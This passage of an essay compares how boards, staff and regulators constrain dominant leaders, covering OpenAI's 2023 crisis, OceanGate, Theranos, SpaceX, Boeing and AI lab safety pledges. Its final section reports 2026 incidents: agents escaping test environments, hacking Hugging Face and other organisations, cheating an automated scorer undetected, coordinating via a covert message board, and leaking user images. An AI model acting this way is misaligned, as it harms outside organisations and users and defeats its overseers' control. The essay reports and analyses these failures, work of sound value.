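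Altman disputed this account, telling the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He criticised how the board had removed him and attributed some of the conflict to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case concerned OpenAI's change from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

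Several of the witnesses had reasons to be unkind to Altman. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies of their own, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could have lost a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company.

### Was the board wrong, or powerless?

The board may have lost because it made a bad decision. The review concluded that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. Murati shared many of Sutskever's complaints but still wanted Altman to stay, because she feared the company would fall apart. The directors had spent months on their case against Altman but apparently little time planning what would happen next, and they appointed two interim chief executives in one weekend.

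The evidence that they were wrong about Altman himself is weaker. Sutskever changed his mind when OpenAI was close to collapse, which mainly shows that he thought the dismissal was doing more harm than good. In 2026 he stood by the substance of his document under oath. Toner and Murati also described problems with Altman's honesty. Three similar accounts are more convincing than one, but these were not fully independent, because Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

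The other explanation is that a board can do little with its legal power when staff and funders side with the leader. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's employees jobs almost at once, and without them OpenAI would have been left with code, model weights and a large computing bill. Any board in that position would have struggled, even with good reasons for removing the leader.

The employees' letter is weak evidence about which explanation is right. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the staff would revolt if the board was wrong about Altman, and a 75% chance if it was right, because their jobs and shares were in danger either way. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance that the board was wrong at only about 55%.

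The two explanations may be connected. Directors who feared that Altman would rally his supporters had reason to act in secret, but the staff then had no grounds for siding with them. A board can dismiss an ordinary chief executive with a poor explanation, but OpenAI's directors needed a case strong enough to persuade people to risk their own money. The crisis therefore supports at least a modest version of the second explanation, that a board needs a stronger case to remove a dominant leader than an ordinary one.

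Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", where AGI means AI with human-level general abilities. The non-profit board was supposed to prevent such control. In 2023 it tried the hardest form of correction, dismissing Altman, and had to reinstate him after staff threatened to resign en masse. The directors never tried to stop a particular release, which would have threatened employees' livelihoods much less. The same staff might have complained about a two-month delay but kept working.

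### What evidence would separate the two explanations

Some of the missing evidence already exists. The full WilmerHale report, Sutskever's document and Altman's detailed answers to it would help independent readers judge whether the directors had good grounds, but not whether better grounds would have saved the board.

To learn whether boards fail because they are wrong about the leader or because their formal power is not enough, researchers would need to compare many attempts to remove a powerful leader. Independent raters could score the evidence each board had, without knowing how the attempt ended. The researchers would also record whether investors backed the leader and whether staff could leave together for another employer. If boards fail mainly because they are wrong, leaders should keep their jobs mainly where the evidence against them was weak. If formal power is not enough, leaders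 should keep their jobs wherever staff and investors backed them, even when the evidence against them was strong.

Cases where staff and capital disagree would be especially useful for judging which matters more. In June 2017 Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber after five large investors demanded it, and more than 1,000 employees then petitioned unsuccessfully for his return. This suggests that capital may matter more than staff, but Uber's employees had no rival offering to hire them all. If leaders survived 30% of attempts to remove them in one group of cases and 10% in another, researchers would need about 60 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

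An AI company could learn something sooner by surveying its employees in confidence. Each would read a short account of a dispute between the board and the chief executive, with the details varied at random. The board would publish strong evidence in some versions and give one vague sentence in others. Some versions would include a job offer from a rival, and in some the board would block a single release instead of dismissing anyone. People are poor at predicting what they would do in a crisis, but because the details were random, the company could still learn whether evidence or a job offer did more to change employees' minds.

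## Safety decisions at OceanGate, Theranos, SpaceX and Boeing

We can learn little about fatal accidents from research on boards, but individual companies show more closely how leaders and boards handle a danger to life. Dominant founders ran OceanGate, Theranos and SpaceX, while hired managers ran Boeing, and all four sold something that could kill people. This section compares who could block a decision at each company, what warnings people gave, what happened to those who gave them, and what outside authority applied.

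### OceanGate

On 18 June 2023, OceanGate's submersible *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Deep-diving submersibles usually have hulls of steel or titanium, but most of *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder.

Several people at OceanGate had formal authority to stop the dive. The company had a six-member board that met regularly, and the company's manual let a "mission director" cancel any dive. But Rush controlled what the board learned, and directors mostly listened to his plans, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral who still considered Rush a hero, told investigators that he had no expertise in marine safety and couldn't recall any director objecting to a plan.

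The mission director had little more power. During a 2021 dive, the mechanism for dropping *Titan*'s weights failed, and the mission director repeatedly ordered the crew to release the whole weight tray so that they could surface. Rush overruled the order because OceanGate had no spare tray. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights came loose. The crew eventually dropped the weights without losing the tray.

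Two senior employees objected to the first *Titan* hull, and both later testified to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, listed 26 components that needed attention. The next day he argued for more testing of the hull in a two-hour meeting, which Rush recorded. Rush replied that "there has to be some confidence in senior management", according to the transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. He fired Lochridge four days after the meeting.

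Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. The OSHA investigator had a large backlog and never began investigating. He emailed the Coast Guard, but the message never reached the right official. Lochridge gave up in December 2018.

Tony Nissen, the engineering director, had more success because the company needed his approval. In 2019 he refused to sign off on the hull after seeing worrying sensor data, which kept it out of that year's *Titanic* expedition. An inspection then found a large crack. Rush fired Nissen too, and left the post vacant before the 2023 expedition. The veto worked only once because Rush could dismiss the person who held it.

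Rush treated earlier dives as proof of safety. In December 2018 he took the first hull to 3,939 metres alone, and the company announced that the dive had "completely validate[d]" its engineering. The crack appeared five months later. The replacement hull made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers to the *Titanic* at about 3,800 metres. In 2023 passengers signed a waiver saying that the submersible had made "fewer than 90 dives", but the scrapped hull had made 49 of them. The new hull had made 35, including 13 to the *Titanic*'s depth.

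By the same calculation as for safe AI releases, 13 safe dives are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21% per dive, and even that was too optimistic for *Titan*. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that the cylinder probably accumulated damage on each dive until it failed. Each safe dive may therefore have made the next one more dangerous. Normal practice would have been to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or thousands of pressure cycles, but OceanGate tested the final hull in a pressure chamber only four times.

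In July 2022 people inside *Titan* heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and its strain readings changed afterwards. OceanGate neither inspected the hull thoroughly nor analysed the data properly. When a contractor raised this and other safety concerns, one of the company's directors told her she lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. Rush seems to have been reassured by *Titan*'s survival, as the volunteers in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were by near misses.

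He also avoided every outside body that could have refused him. The Coast Guard inspects submersibles that carry paying passengers, so OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists". It asked about registering *Titan* in the Bahamas but dropped the idea when it learned that this required certification by a classification society, a private body that checks ships against technical standards. *Titan* was not registered in any country and made its *Titanic* dives in international waters. Canadian investigators noted that oversight of submersibles depends largely on owners asking for it.

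Rush had a reasonable complaint about the rules. The Coast Guard generally limited the passenger submersibles it certified to 150 feet, and its investigators later recommended a clearer route for novel designs. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from the US transport accident investigator, also found the rules and voluntary guidance inadequate. But classification societies offered certification, and other commercial operators had built a strong safety record under established deep-sea protocols. Voluntary oversight worked only for the companies that chose to accept it, and the White House accord on AI has the same weakness.

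OceanGate also shows the danger of relying on a leader's own stake in the outcome to ensure safety. Rush lent the company $1.85 million in its last year and was aboard when the hull failed, so few leaders will have a stronger incentive than he did to get a safety decision right.

### Theranos

Theranos, which began selling blood tests to the public in 2013, claimed that its portable analyser could run a full range of them on a few drops of blood. According to Securities and Exchange Commission allegations reported by ABA Journal, the analyser handled only a small number of tests, and the company ran most on other manufacturers' machines. A wrong result can lead a doctor to miss a disease or prescribe a dangerous dose.

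Nobody inside Theranos could overrule its founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Her shares carried extra votes and gave her 99.7% of the vote, according to *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company. Carreyrou writes that in 2008, when the board was stronger, the directors decided to replace Holmes after two executives told them her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. She talked them out of it in a single meeting, and both executives soon lost their jobs.

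Theranos's later board included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, the former defence secretary William Perry and the general James Mattis. Another director, Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate, but the board had little expertise in laboratory testing. The directors' reputations reassured investors, even though the directors couldn't tell whether the machines worked.

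Some Theranos employees recognized problems with its tests. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, repeatedly raised doubts about accuracy and resigned in 2014. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, complained to Holmes about the company's quality checks and then to his grandfather George, who sided with her. Theranos's lawyers later pressured Tyler heavily. His colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, in September 2015.

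Inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that failings at its California laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". In July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes for two years from owning or running a laboratory. The inspectors had a legal right to see the company's records and, unlike most of the directors, knew how a laboratory should be run.

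Still, regulators acted late at Theranos. The Food and Drug Administration generally didn't review tests that a laboratory had designed for its own use, so Theranos could sell most of its tests without prior approval. An inspector had visited in 2013, but Carreyrou reports that the company kept its own devices out of sight. Cheung probably helped the 2015 inspection a great deal by telling inspectors what to look for.

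Theranos differs from OceanGate because dishonesty was central to it. KQED reported in 2018 that the SEC had accused the company, Holmes and its former president of a "massive fraud" that raised more than $700 million. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges and gave up her voting control, according to the SEC. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. We can therefore learn little from her case about sincere overconfidence, but more about boards, because directors who can't check a technical claim can't tell an honest founder from a dishonest one.

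### SpaceX

SpaceX is the best case for letting a forceful founder take risks. Elon Musk started the company in 2002 and has long controlled most of the votes. Its first three rockets failed. The first caught fire in March 2006 after a corroded nut let fuel leak. A year later, propellant sloshing in a tank sent the second out of control. The third was lost in August 2008 when its spent first stage hit the second stage. The fourth reached orbit that September, when the company had almost no money left.

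SpaceX's engineers ranked propellant sloshing eleventh among the risks to the second Falcon 1 flight, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), and the company flew without the baffles that would have damped it. That was a mistake, but nobody was aboard when the rocket failed, and the engineers learned within minutes what to fix. A cautious board might well have closed the company after the third failure. Founder control makes sense for risks like these, where the owners bear most of the loss and feedback is fast.

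Musk needed NASA's agreement to fly its astronauts. In 2014 NASA gave SpaceX a $2.6 billion contract to carry them to the International Space Station. The contract required a design with no more than about a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. Showing this through flights alone would have taken about 800 safe ones in a row, so NASA relied on analysis and tests instead. It wanted seven flights of the final version of the rocket before astronauts used it, and the contract's milestones included an uncrewed trip to the station and an in-flight test of the escape system.

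When a SpaceX rocket carrying cargo to the space station broke up in 2015, NASA also formed its own view of the cause. SpaceX blamed a defective part in a strut, but NASA put more of the blame on the company for choosing an industrial-grade part and not testing it adequately. In April 2019, a capsule that had returned from the station the month before exploded on the ground while SpaceX was preparing for the escape test. Engineers traced the explosion to a leaking valve and redesigned the system, and SpaceX flew its first two astronauts in May 2020.

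People who worked elsewhere could warn about SpaceX's plans without the risk that Musk would fire them. In 2015 Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who led a NASA advisory committee, objected to SpaceX's plan to fuel its rocket with the crew aboard. In 2016 a SpaceX rocket exploded during fuelling, with nobody on it. NASA spent years reviewing the plan before accepting it, on condition that SpaceX first demonstrate the procedure repeatedly.

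By the end of 2025 SpaceX had carried dozens of people to orbit without a death. One company's record cannot show how much of that is due to Musk, his engineers or NASA. The first crewed flight came about three years later than planned, partly because of NASA's checks and partly because Congress had underfunded the programme. Meanwhile, the United States had to buy seats from Russia.

SpaceX's record is worse where outsiders had less influence. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014, including amputations, and one death. Regulators had imposed only small fines. The comparison is rough, since factory work and spaceflight involve different dangers, but Musk was in charge of both.

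### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had no controlling founder, and its board could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Dennis Muilenburg, an engineer who had spent his career at the company, took the job in 2015. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

In both 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like older 737s, but it relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it. Boeing hadn't described it in the pilots' manual and had assumed that crews would react correctly within seconds. Indonesian investigators also found failings in maintenance and in the crew's response.

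Boeing staff had noticed safety problems before the crashes. A US House committee reported in 2020 that an engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory, urged his superiors in 2018 to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. They kept the line running, and he retired that summer. After the first crash he wrote to Muilenburg and then to the board, without success. His warnings were about manufacturing, though, and investigators didn't trace the crashes to it.

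Unlike *Titan*, the MAX needed and received government approval. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. After the first crash, the FAA's analysis suggested that MCAS could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

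Replacing a founder with managers and a mostly independent board doesn't by itself protect the public, and neither does a regulator that relies on the company for its information.

### The duty to monitor critical safety risks

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. The suit relied on a duty of oversight that the state's courts set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* says directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reasonable system for learning about a critical risk, or by having a system and consciously ignoring its warnings.

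Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that lawyers have called a claim against directors for failed oversight possibly the hardest to win in corporate law. Such claims became somewhat easier to win in 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for such a company, so the board needed some way to monitor it.

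In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it ignored red flags between the first and the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers but let those against the directors go ahead, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

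The ruling came before any trial, when a judge largely accepts what the shareholders allege, so it didn't establish that the directors had broken the law. Zurn also wrote that if the documents Boeing had handed over contained nothing in the directors' favour, it was reasonable to infer that no such information existed (quoted in Weil, 2021). Directors now have good reason to discuss safety and keep minutes of it, but a board can do both and still believe everything management tells it.

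Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. The crashes had cost the company about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss. Insurers paid it. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and bereaved families had to bring their own claims.

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations too. Their directors would find it hard to argue that the safety of frontier models isn't critical to the business, so they probably need a system that brings safety problems to the board. But directors can meet this duty by paying attention, even if their decisions turn out to be wrong, and the duty gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release.

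### What these cases cannot show

This section includes three of these companies because they failed famously and SpaceX because it succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often founder-controlled companies have disasters. Many founders whose boards rarely challenge them have presumably sold dangerous products for decades without hurting anyone, and no investigator has written a long report about them.

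Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose that employees at 610 of 1,000 companies give equally serious warnings, and that 10 of those companies, and none of the others, then have a disaster. Only 1.6% of the warnings came before a disaster, so a leader who stopped work after every warning would nearly always have stopped when no disaster was coming. Someone who read only the investigations of the 10 disasters would find a warning in every case and conclude that leaders ignore obvious signs.

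Stafford, an eminent figure, wrote a letter objecting to SpaceX's plan to fuel its rockets with astronauts aboard, and within a year a rocket exploded during fuelling. If a crew had later died that way, accounts of SpaceX would probably feature his warning prominently. SpaceX now routinely fuels its rockets with astronauts aboard, and few people remember that he objected.

This doesn't excuse Rush. The useful test is what a leader does to find out whether a warning is right, which we can judge without knowing the outcome. NASA demanded demonstrations. Rush had a cracked hull, a loud bang and strain readings to go on, and he could have had the readings analysed for a tiny fraction of what a submersible costs.

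The evidence is also uneven, because investigators interviewed the people Rush had fired, but Rush was dead and couldn't respond to their accounts. These accidents were also smaller than the ones that worry AI researchers. Regulators could ground the MAX after two crashes, but the worst kind of AI accident might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### When outside authority works

With those limits in mind, the cases suggest that outside authority separates the good outcomes from the bad ones better than the type of leader does. SpaceX's founder had as much control as Rush or Holmes, and Boeing had no such founder. Outside authority seems to have protected people when the company needed approval before going ahead, and when the approver had its own expertise, could see the raw evidence and didn't depend on the leader. NASA met all these conditions at SpaceX. OceanGate had no such body,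 at Theranos it arrived two years late, and at Boeing the FAA had given much of the approval work back to the company.

Comparisons within a company are more convincing, because the leaders and culture are roughly the same. NASA also hired Boeing to carry astronauts in its Starliner capsule. Software errors spoiled Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, and a NASA manager, Steve Stich, admitted the next year that the agency had watched SpaceX more closely because SpaceX's methods were less conventional. In other words, NASA inspected Boeing's work less closely because of its long track record, and missed serious faults. By 2024 NASA was less trusting. When thrusters failed on Starliner's first crewed flight, Boeing argued that the capsule could bring its two astronauts home, but NASA refused and sent it back empty. It landed safely, so nobody knows whether the refusal saved the astronauts'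 lives or only kept them in space for several extra months.

Authority also has to be backed by a serious penalty. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket after the FAA refused to waive a requirement meant to protect the public from a blast. The prototype crashed on landing and injured no one. The FAA made SpaceX investigate and briefly halted its tests, but didn't fine the company. SpaceX disregarded the FAA on this occasion, but it obeyed NASA, which was paying it billions of dollars and could withhold a flight.

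Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is a possible counterexample. Congress has barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety on private spaceflights, yet by the end of 2025 the company had flown people to the edge of space more than a dozen times without a death. *Titan* made about as many dives to the *Titanic*'s depth, so Blue Origin's record proves little so far. A few hundred more flights without a death would be much stronger evidence.

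The pattern could also become impossible to disprove. After any accident at a regulated company, someone can say that the regulator wasn't independent enough, as critics said of the FAA. A fair test would have experts rate the outside oversight of many aviation, medical and chemical products at the time of approval, before their safety records were known. Researchers would then compare deaths per flight, patient or tonne, allowing for how dangerous each product was to begin with. If products with strong independent approval turned out no safer than the rest, the case for requiring it would be much weaker. It would be weaker still if delays caused more deaths than refusals prevented, which is a real possibility for medicines and perhaps for some uses of AI.

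## What AI lab leaders have predicted, promised and done

AI company leaders also have a record on AI itself, which is closer to frontier-risk decisions than their record on revenue or product launches. They have forecast AI progress, and they have written and later rewritten safety rules for their own companies. In 2026 they also had to deal with AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that broke into other organisations' computers.

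### Forecasts of what AI could do

A forecast needs a date and a fairly clear outcome before anyone can score it. These are some of the best-known ones.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | Right |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring systems that can work out new insights | Right |
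| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's chat with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | Right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year | Too early |
| Amodei, May 2025 | A one-person company worth $1 billion will appear in 2026 (70–80% confident) | Not yet by June 2026 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | His drug company will have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025 | Missed, and moved to the end of 2026 |
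| Hassabis, April 2025 | Human-level AI is five to ten years away | Open until 2035 |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Too early |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too early |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across America by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed |

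Altman made his forecast in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, when the best language models still tended to lose coherence after a page or two. His forecast for 2026 was even more accurate. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

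Amodei's best forecast isn't in the table because it has no single deadline. In 2020 he and three other future co-founders of Anthropic helped write *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Many experts doubted that this would continue, but it did. His mistakes have mostly been about how quickly the rest of the economy would follow. He predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within months, but more than a year later, in June 2026, he reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies.

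His forecast of a one-person company is one of the few that include a probability, so it can be scored exactly. If no such company appears by the end of December, a forecast of 75% loses 0.56 points under the squared-error rule that Mellers and Tetlock used. A forecast of 50% would lose only 0.25.

Hassabis has been more cautious about dates. After DeepMind's program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a film crew recorded Hassabis telling a colleague that they could solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind had largely solved it by the end of 2020. But he gave no deadline, and the remark would probably have stayed obscure if the project had failed.

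Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are different because they were repeatedly too optimistic. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without touching the controls, eight years after Musk's deadline for such a trip and with the owner still in the driver's seat. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors aboard. Musk got quick, clear feedback each time a deadline passed, but his next deadline was usually just as optimistic. He may not have believed all of these forecasts, since Tesla was selling a "Full Self-Driving" option to customers. The other leaders also have products to sell, and forecasting rapid progress helps them raise money.

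Even so, Altman and Amodei seem to be skilled at forecasting AI capabilities, and Musk was right about the direction of AI long before most people took it seriously. But their successes aren't independent. Nearly everyone who founded an AI company in 2010 or 2015 expected fast progress, so they were all right when it came. They also helped make their forecasts come true by spending billions of dollars on building AI.

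### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of harm are harder to score, partly because a good one may prevent the harm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Amodei was then one of OpenAI's research leaders. Nine months later the company released the model, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, so it may have been a sensible precaution, but the danger was much smaller than OpenAI had feared.

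Musk wrote in November 2014 that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. No such event happened in those ten years. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. But in June 2026, almost three years after his testimony, Amodei was still writing that biological risks "may soon follow" the risks of cyberattacks. His forecast may have been too early, or the safeguards may have worked.

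In his June essay, Amodei also expected "serious AI autonomy risks" to come after the biological ones. By then, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had begun acting outside their permitted limits, and neither company had recognised how serious this was. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations' systems since April. Amodei was right to worry about autonomy, but he described it as a future danger when he could have learned from his own company's records that it was already present.

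Other forecasts of harm are still open. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In September 2026 he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is unusually specific, and its deadline is September 2027. But if no such attack happens by then, it may be because the agents were incapable of it or because the labs contained them.

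Forecasting capabilities comes closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition than forecasting harm does. Capability forecasters can extend a smooth curve and find out every few months whether they were right. Forecasting harm also requires guessing what attackers will want, which safeguards will fail and who will notice, with few past cases to learn from. The leaders' success at forecasting capabilities is therefore only a weak reason to trust their forecasts of harm.

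### What happened to the safety promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December with the Preparedness Framework, which set the levels of danger at which it would stop releasing a model or developing it further. Both companies have since changed these rules.

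| Revision | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | More specific danger thresholds, each with required safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three | More frequent tests would be rushed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A separate category for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on safeguards | Persuasion as a tracked danger; rules may relax if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | Other company rules cover persuasion; a rival's release could change the overall risk |
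| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases | The promise to pause even if others don't | Pausing alone wouldn't help if rivals carried on |

Some of this loosening is reasonable. The companies wrote the early rules before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and a rushed test every three months may be worse than a careful one every six months. OpenAI also committed to relaxing its rules to match a rival only if it says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

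In February 2026, Anthropic made a more serious change when it withdrew its promise to stop. Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. He may well be right, but a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. A smaller change in May 2025 was also awkwardly timed. Anthropic narrowed its stronger security rules so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing the first model that needed those rules.

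The companies have also kept some demanding promises. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to that model, and OpenAI did the same for an agent it released in July 2025, which it treated as a biological danger without firm evidence that it was one. OpenAI did much worse on its July 2023 pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

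In February 2025, Google ended its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-signed the accompanying announcement, which cited global competition. This somewhat weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's impression that he keeps his word, though the pledge was Google's and he couldn't have kept it alone. Musk's xAI said it would publish a final safety framework by May 2025 and did so three months late, after launching a new flagship model. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

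All four leaders' companies have loosened, dropped or missed at least one safety commitment. Three of them gave competition as a reason, which suggests that outsiders should expect a voluntary promise to last only until keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage to a rival.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Some of the test problems may have been impossible to solve. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

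| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | May | April |
| Company found its models responsible | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| What prompted the discovery | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July, so OpenAI took 12 days to find out that it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

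There had been earlier signs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until July. The agents had turned a file-sharing system into a message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the system and wiped the board, the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

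OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, within a day of learning about it. Its first account made the company look better than the later evidence did. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without mentioning that its alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. In late August OpenAI admitted in a 37-page report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

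OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were after the test's solutions. The agents could already produce answers, and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat without being detected. OpenAI had limited the study to 7–13 July, so it didn't cover the missed signals of May and June, which matter most for judging OpenAI's managers.

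Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a less dramatic failure that went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic had told its models that a test environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left it connected. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case a model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while in another a newer model stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

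Anthropic found the three incidents by checking 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500, so someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. That partly explains why nobody had noticed. But once Anthropic decided to look, it found all three within two days. It called the review "proactive", although it began only after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the victims hadn't noticed anything, so they might never have learned of the break-ins if OpenAI had kept quiet.

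Experts disagree about what went wrong. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, criticised basic cybersecurity at OpenAI in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), but was more concerned that current training can give agents goals of their own. It warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Anthropic thinks its own incidents were mainly operational failures. The distinction matters less than it might seem for judging leaders, because they are responsible for both training and security.

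More incidents became public in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

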